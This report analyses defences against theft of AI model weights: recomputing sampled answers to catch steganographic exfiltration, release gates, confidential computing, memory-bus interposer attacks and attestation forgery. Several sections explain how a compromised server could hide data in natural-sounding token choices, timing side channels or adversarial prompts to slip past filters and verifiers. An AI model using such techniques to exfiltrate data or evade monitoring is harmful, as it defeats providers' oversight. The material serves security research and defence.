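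Brown and colleagues therefore assume that a thief who controls the server will open ordinary customer accounts, ask questions and have the server hide pieces of the weights in its answers. The traffic looks normal in both amount and format. Anything hidden in ordinary text would also bypass Das's release gate.

Rinberg and colleagues describe filters that search the answers for strange text. Simple ones look for long strings of numbers, and better ones use a language model to measure how surprising the text is. A careful thief can get past both by hiding data in text that reads naturally. They also cite a 2002 proof by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn that, if one-way functions exist, then for any efficient filter there is some way of hiding data that the filter flags hardly more often than honest text. The hidden message can be almost as large as the randomness of the honest text allows. This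 method may take an impractical amount of computation, but the result suggests that a provider should reduce the server's freedom to choose its words instead of trying to recognise suspicious ones.

### Recomputing the answers

A model normally draws its tokens at random, so a dishonest server can choose any plausible word and claim it was drawn by chance. But the random numbers come from a computer program, and anyone who knows its starting value, called the seed, can generate them again. Rinberg and colleagues use this to check answers. The provider records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server then picks some of these records at random, runs the same model with the same seed, and compares the results.

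In the earlier example, the next word after "Take the tablets with" is "water" with probability 0.7, "food" with probability 0.2 and "milk" with probability 0.1. A server can draw a token by using a seed to generate a number between 0 and 1, then choosing "water" if the number is below 0.7, "food" if it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and "milk" otherwise. If the seed gives 0.65, an honest server must write "water". A server that writes "milk" can be caught by repeating the draw with the same seed, even though no text filter would flag the word.

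In practice, two honest computers don't always get the same result, because they round as they calculate, which makes the result depend on the order of the calculation. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A GPU may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling. Suppose the random number is 0.69995. If the server calculates the probability of "water" as 0.7000, it writes "water", but a verifier that calculates 0.6999 gets "food".

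The verifier has to accept both words, and a dishonest server can choose between them. If the verifier would accept any of $a_t$ tokens at position $t$, the whole answer can carry at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 a_t$$

hidden bits. At most positions only one token is acceptable, which adds nothing to the sum. In the experiments, rounding left the choice open for about 2 per cent of tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method left less than 0.5 per cent of the hidden channel's theoretical capacity, so a thief would need more than 200 times as long. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service with about a terabyte of traffic a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

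The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The rate is below $10^{-2}$ (1 per cent) in the abstract but $10^{-2}$ per cent, a hundred times lower, in the introduction. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the scoring does, a thousand-token answer would produce about ten false alarms at the first rate and 0.1 at the second. The provider would have to combine many scores before accusing anyone. The best way to do that depends on whether the thief spreads the data over many accounts or concentrates it in a few, and the paper leaves the choice of method to the provider.

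The factor of 200 also somewhat overstates how much the method would slow a thief. It is measured against a theoretical maximum, which a thief would reach only by choosing freely from the whole vocabulary at every step. That would produce gibberish, which even a simple filter would catch. The method would slow a thief who was already writing natural text by a smaller factor.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token can carry at most 16.6 bits, and 0.5 per cent of that is 0.083 bits, or 83 bits for a thousand-token answer. At that rate, a 256-bit key would fit into four answers, while four trillion bits would take about 48 billion. At nearly 3 million answers a day, the peak Anthropic reported for the Alibaba campaign, the larger transfer would take about 44 years, or 13 if the thief first compressed the weights to 1.15 bits each.

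Rinberg and colleagues warned that a thief might find prompts that give the server more room to hide data in its outputs. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that such prompts can double the remaining capacity and reduce the slowdown from 200 times to about 100 times. Stealing the whole model would still be very slow, but the result shows that capacity measured on ordinary conversations is not an upper limit. Commercial services also often speed up a large model by having a smaller one draft tokens for it to check. The experiments did not cover this technique, and some versions of it would force the verifier to accept more tokens.

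Verifying answers takes less hardware time than producing them. The verifier already has the complete text, so it can check every position in one pass instead of generating the tokens one after another, which uses the hardware much more efficiently. It also doesn't need to check every answer. If one answer in a hundred contains altered tokens, a random sample of 460 answers will include at least one altered answer with 99 per cent probability.

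A provider can run these checks after customers have received their answers, or hold each answer back until it passes. Checking afterwards keeps the service fast but can only reveal a theft, and someone then has to respond. Holding answers back would keep altered ones from being sent, but every customer would wait longer.

### What the check takes for granted

The limit on hidden bits holds only if the thief can send data out only through the text of the answers. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly assume no side channels, such as timing, cache access or power use. This assumption matters a great deal for a server that streams its answers. If a thief could distinguish two lengths of pause between tokens, the pauses alone could carry up to one bit per token, about 12 times as much as the check leaves in the text. The check would not detect this because the recomputed words would still match,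 so the provider would have to control the timing separately.

The verifier must also be uncompromised. It needs a copy of the same weights and may run similar software, so an attacker who broke into the serving system could try to break into the verifier in the same way. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on isolated hardware with simpler code, or having several independent teams run their own verifiers. A verifier needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so the provider can limit its outgoing traffic far more tightly than a customer-facing server's.

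The records also have to be complete and accurate. If the server can send an answer without recording it, or record a different answer, the verifier won't check what was actually sent. The attacker must not know which answers the verifier will pick, since the server could then generate those correctly and hide data in the rest. The attacker must not be able to choose the seeds either, because that would let them influence the words without causing a mismatch.

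Even if all these conditions hold, the check confirms only that the answers came from the right model. Every answer the model actually produced passes, including the millions that someone copying it might collect to train a student model.

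## What protection is left when an enforcement component is compromised?

Recomputing answers exposes a dishonest server only if the attacker has not also taken over the verifier. A release gate depends on more components than this check does. Das's design relies on labelling code, a validator, a usage count, a secret key and the gate itself, all of which depend on firmware and hardware. An attestation service checks the machines, and administrators can change most of the system.

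Let $p_i$ be the chance that an attacker takes over component $i$ within a year. If the components fail independently, the chance of losing at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

With eight components and a 2 per cent chance for each, that is about 15 per cent. The damage depends on which one fails:

| Component the attacker controls | What the attacker gains | What still holds |
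|---|---|---|
| Labelling code | Protected data leaves as ordinary text, without a count | Controls on correctly labelled data, and limits on total outgoing traffic |
| Validator | Approval for the wrong customer, data or destination | The maximum, if the count's store enforces it separately |
| Usage count | Any number of releases of a permitted kind | Rules about who may receive which kind of data |
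| Secret key | Forged authorities | Checks that the gate makes without the key |
| Gate | All protected data that reaches the gate | Data that nobody sends there, usually including the weights |
| Attestation service | Approval for an unprotected machine, which may then receive keys | Machines that already hold their keys |
| Firmware, hardware or an administrator's account | Often all of the above on that machine | Other machines, and any memory the chip hides from administrators |

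### A false label

The labelling code may be the easiest target if it is part of the serving software, which has to read whatever customers send. In August 2025, the security company Wiz described a chain of flaws in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server that could let someone without an account take control of the server. Nvidia released a fix. That November, the security company Oligo reported that one piece of unsafe code appeared in serving software from Meta and Nvidia and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang, because developers had copied it.

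An attacker with that kind of control could label log-probabilities as ordinary text. Das calls this "a real gap if left unaddressed" and notes that stronger cryptography at the gate would not help, because mislabelled data never reaches it. He proposes assigning the label, or rechecking it, inside the protected domain that runs the gate.

The second check stops an attacker who controls only the serving software from simply changing a label. But it can catch a false label only if it examines the outputs labelled as ordinary, so ordinary text must enter the protected domain for that check. It could still skip the count and the authority.

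The check would probably also miss numbers that a compromised server hides in its choice of words. An attacker who takes over the check has the same power as one who controlled the original labels.

Das's remedy therefore moves the trust to a component that is harder to reach, which is an improvement as long as that component is simple. A large classifier inside the protected domain would add complicated code that reads data chosen by the attacker, and Anderson's requirement that it be tested completely would be hard to meet. A provider could instead build a public exit that accepts only token numbers, up to a maximum per answer. This would take very little code and would block weights and probabilities in their usual form, leaving the choice of tokens as the main place to hide data.

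### A stolen key

Copying one of Das's authorities gains an attacker nothing, because each works only once and only for particular data. But Das concedes that an attacker who copies the key can forge an authority for any release within the key's scope.

The thief still has to get the data and the forged authority to the gate. In the reference implementation, the gate also checks that a reservation is open. If a production gate looked this up in a store that the thief could not change, the thief could not use the key alone to get a 101st response for the partner company. The thief could still redirect a response that the partner had reserved, or replace it with more sensitive data.

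The provider has to notice that the key was stolen and then replace it. Advancing the security epoch does not stop the forgeries, because the thief can write the new epoch number into the next one. A forged authority looks exactly like a real one, but the issuer has no record of it, so comparing the issuer's records with the gate's would reveal it.

The reference implementation uses a message authentication code, which is created and checked with the same key, so any gate that can check an authority can also forge one. With a digital signature, the issuer would keep a private key and the gates would need only a public one. An attacker who compromised one gate could then release whatever passed through it, but could not forge authorities for the others. Giving each gate a separate key would have a similar effect.

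Das recommends keeping keys in protected hardware. He also says an insider with root access (full control of the operating system) or physical possession of the accelerator can generally get around the whole architecture by reading memory or intercepting data between chips. Confidential computing is meant to take some of this power away from administrators.

### What confidential computing protects

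Cloud companies run their customers' virtual machines under a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read all of the machines' memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how an AMD technology prevents this by having the processor encrypt each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, creates and manages these keys.

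Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from swapping two blocks of memory or restoring a block's old contents. So the chip also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block, and checks it when software uses the memory. The hypervisor can still pause or stop the virtual machine, because the hypervisor controls the computer's resources.

Intel's equivalent is called TDX. Nvidia's confidential GPUs rely on one of these processors, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Each GPU has its own identity key, fixed in the chip, and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

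Encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU addresses a real threat. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) cite an attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording this traffic. They also point out that the GPU does not encrypt its own main memory. It controls which software may read the weights stored there, but someone who could probe the memory directly might still recover them.

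Attestation lets an outsider check that these protections are in place. When a virtual machine starts, the secure processor computes a fingerprint of its initial contents and signs a report containing it. The signing key comes from a secret in the chip, and AMD's certificates show that the chip is genuine. A provider can therefore give the decryption key for its weights only to machines it has approved.

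As Asad and colleagues note, an attestation report on software with a backdoor is just as valid as any other. The launch fingerprint also stays the same if someone breaks into the software after launch. A machine running a vulnerable version of Triton would pass the check if the provider had approved that version.

The hypervisor, the host's operating system and the cloud company's management tools no longer have to be trusted. AMD, the provider's own software and anyone with physical access to the running machine still do. Asad and colleagues describe this as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. That concentration makes the secrets behind AMD's and Intel's signatures very valuable to an attacker.

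### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that they built their equipment for less than 1,000 dollars, with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about 170,000 dollars. KU Leuven, a Belgian university whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, puts the cost of that attack at under 50 euros, and Keysight (2025), a maker of measuring equipment, puts the cost of WireTap at about 1,000 dollars.

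| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | about $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, indirectly, Nvidia's confidential GPUs |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the two DDR4 attacks apply to third-generation Xeon processors, and that the TEE.fail attack extends WireTap to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6.

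WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same. An observer can recognise repeated values without knowing the encryption key, and sometimes work out what they are. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up this safeguard to support a terabyte on servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

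Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign a report for any software on any computer, including one with no protection at all. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with evidence from a GPU in a different computer, which software on a properly protected processor would normally prevent. One opened server can therefore endanger weights it never held, because a provider that accepts every valid report could send its decryption key to an unprotected machine.

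TEE.fail requires both physical access and a modified operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports an estimate of three minutes for the attack. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. SecurityWeek notes that a Battering RAM device can stay on a memory module unnoticed, so an attacker could perhaps install one before delivery instead of visiting the data centre while the server is running.

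The chipmakers replied that they don't promise protection against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about Battering RAM. Intel also kept its earlier position. Nvidia excludes physical attacks too, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced by Wombatech (2025).

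These replies are consistent with the published threat models, but the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building. SEV-SNP's threat model includes attacks by this company through its software but excludes attacks that require opening the server. A model provider that rents machines is therefore protected against a hacker who takes over the cloud's software, but must trust the cloud's technicians.

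AMD has sometimes added defenses against attacks that require physical access. After BadRAM, a 2024 attack that used about ten dollars' worth of equipment, it added a startup check of the server's memory layout. Another attack, Battering RAM, bypassed this check by acting after startup. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates, beginning in November 2025, for a different attack that also requires physical access.

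### Forging reports without opening the server

Shen and Qin (2026) removed the need for physical access on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, they used software alone to extract the secret behind the processors' attestation reports. Their attacker controls the host computer and can replace its firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely.

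The attack defeats a protection against old firmware. AMD expects to find flaws in its firmware, so it gives each version a different signing key. In simplified form, if $s$ is the chip's secret and $H$ a hash function, version $v$ receives

$$s_v = H^{\,255-v}(s)$$

which means that the chip applies $H$ to the secret $255-v$ times. Version 5 gets the result of 250 rounds and version 6 the result of 249. Anyone with version 6's value can apply $H$ once more to get version 5's, but nobody can feasibly go the other way. An attacker who breaks version 5 should therefore be unable to sign a report that claims to come from version 6.

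This works only while $s$ stays secret. Shen and Qin extracted $s$, so they could calculate the value for every version and forge a report for firmware that the machine was not running. A firmware update cannot restore trust in that chip's reports, because it does not change $s$.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that the company closed the first stage of the attack in 2021 and that it is impossible on newer firmware. According to Shen and Qin, AMD saw no need to act on the second stage because it depends on the first. AMD's answer is weak because an attacker who controls the host can install the old firmware, extract the secret and then claim to be running the new firmware, which the system of versions was meant to prevent.

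The demonstration covers only Milan processors, and a forged report still identifies the chip as Milan. A model provider can therefore refuse to send keys to processors of that generation.

Newer processors have had other flaws. A February bulletin from AMD (2026) describes one that could let a privileged attacker switch on a debugging interface inside the chip. A May bulletin from AMD (2026) describes another that could let an administrator run code on the secure processor. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* confirms that a malicious hypervisor could corrupt protected memory on fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors. AMD issues updates for the flaws in the February and May bulletins, and a provider can require those updates before it releases a key, though the provider then relies on the reported version being true.

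### Matching defences to attackers

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting a deployed model's weights, storing them on secure servers and limiting access according to people's roles. How far such measures are enough depends on who wants the weights. Another RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defines five security levels by the strongest attack that a developer could probably stop:

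| Level | Attack |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these |

The report assumes an amateur can spend up to 1,000 dollars, enough for the equipment in any of the three memory attacks. But an amateur could not easily get into a guarded data centre and modify a running server. An employee could, or an intelligence service that recruited one. Cheap equipment therefore matters most to a provider that cannot control who touches its machines. Software flaws such as the one in Triton are a greater concern for a provider trying to reach the lower levels, because an outsider could exploit them over the network.

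### Relying less on any one component

If a release needs approval from two components, each with a 2 per cent chance of compromise, the chance that an attacker compromises both is 0.04 per cent if they fail independently. A further 0.5 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes both at once raises the total to about 0.54 per cent, so most of the remaining risk comes from what the two have in common. Oligo found the same code in several serving systems, which is a good reason not to run the gate and its verifier on similar software.

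Splitting a key applies this idea to secrets. A provider can choose a random number $r$ as long as the key $k$, then store $r$ on one machine and $k \oplus r$ on another ($\oplus$ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ). Neither part alone reveals anything about the key. But a machine that joins the parts to sign a release holds the whole key while it does so. Requiring two authorities, from two issuers with different keys, avoids this weakness. However, the service then stops if either issuer fails, unless the provider sets up three issuers and requires any two.

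Administrators' powers need the same separation, so that no one who can change the release policy also controls the keys or the count. Anthropic's rule that two people must authorise certain actions follows this principle. It protects against one dishonest employee, but not against two who cooperate or an attacker who steals two authorisers' accounts. RAND's guide gives reasons for restricting access but does not measure how often such rules prevent theft.

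Reducing the amount of trusted code has the clearest record of limiting the damage from a compromise. SEV-SNP removes the hypervisor from the trusted code, so an ordinary break-in there doesn't expose every customer's memory. AMD's security bulletins show that the remaining code still has flaws, but an attacker has fewer places to look for them.

Das would eventually put the gate in hardware, possibly at the accelerator's exit, in the controllers for its memory and data transfers, or at the network connection. An administrator could not rewrite such a gate, but the provider could not easily repair it either. For example, Intel cannot update its memory encryption, and AMD cannot change the start-up code built into Milan chips. Nobody has published tests of such a hardware gate, so its benefits are still a prediction.

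Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestation reports only from a list of processors known to be in secure buildings. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless. Several blockchain projects, which often let strangers contribute machines, are adopting this or a check on the machine's location. A model provider with its own data centres could make such a list more easily, since it already knows which processors it bought. The list does not help if someone tampers with one of the listed machines.

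Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to make stolen memory less useful. Serving software usually places a model's weights in large continuous blocks, so someone who copies the GPU's memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM shuffles the weights and scatters them across the memory, while the serving software keeps a map of where they are. It also limits how fast data can move between the computer and the GPU. In tests with LLaMA and Qwen models, Jain and colleagues report almost normal speed and strong resistance to attacks that copy memory or record traffic.

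They describe the goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and the numbers support that description. Suppose the 14 gigabytes of the seven-billion-weight LLaMA are scattered in 7,000 pieces of 2 megabytes. The pieces can be in $7{,}000!$ different orders, far too many to try one by one. But a record of the correct order takes only

$$\log_2(7{,}000!) \approx 79{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

or about 10 kilobytes. An attacker who has copied all the pieces needs only this small map, and may be able to reconstruct parts of it from patterns in the weights. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that CloakLM does not protect against someone who can read the map or has taken over the serving machine's operating system, hypervisor or firmware.
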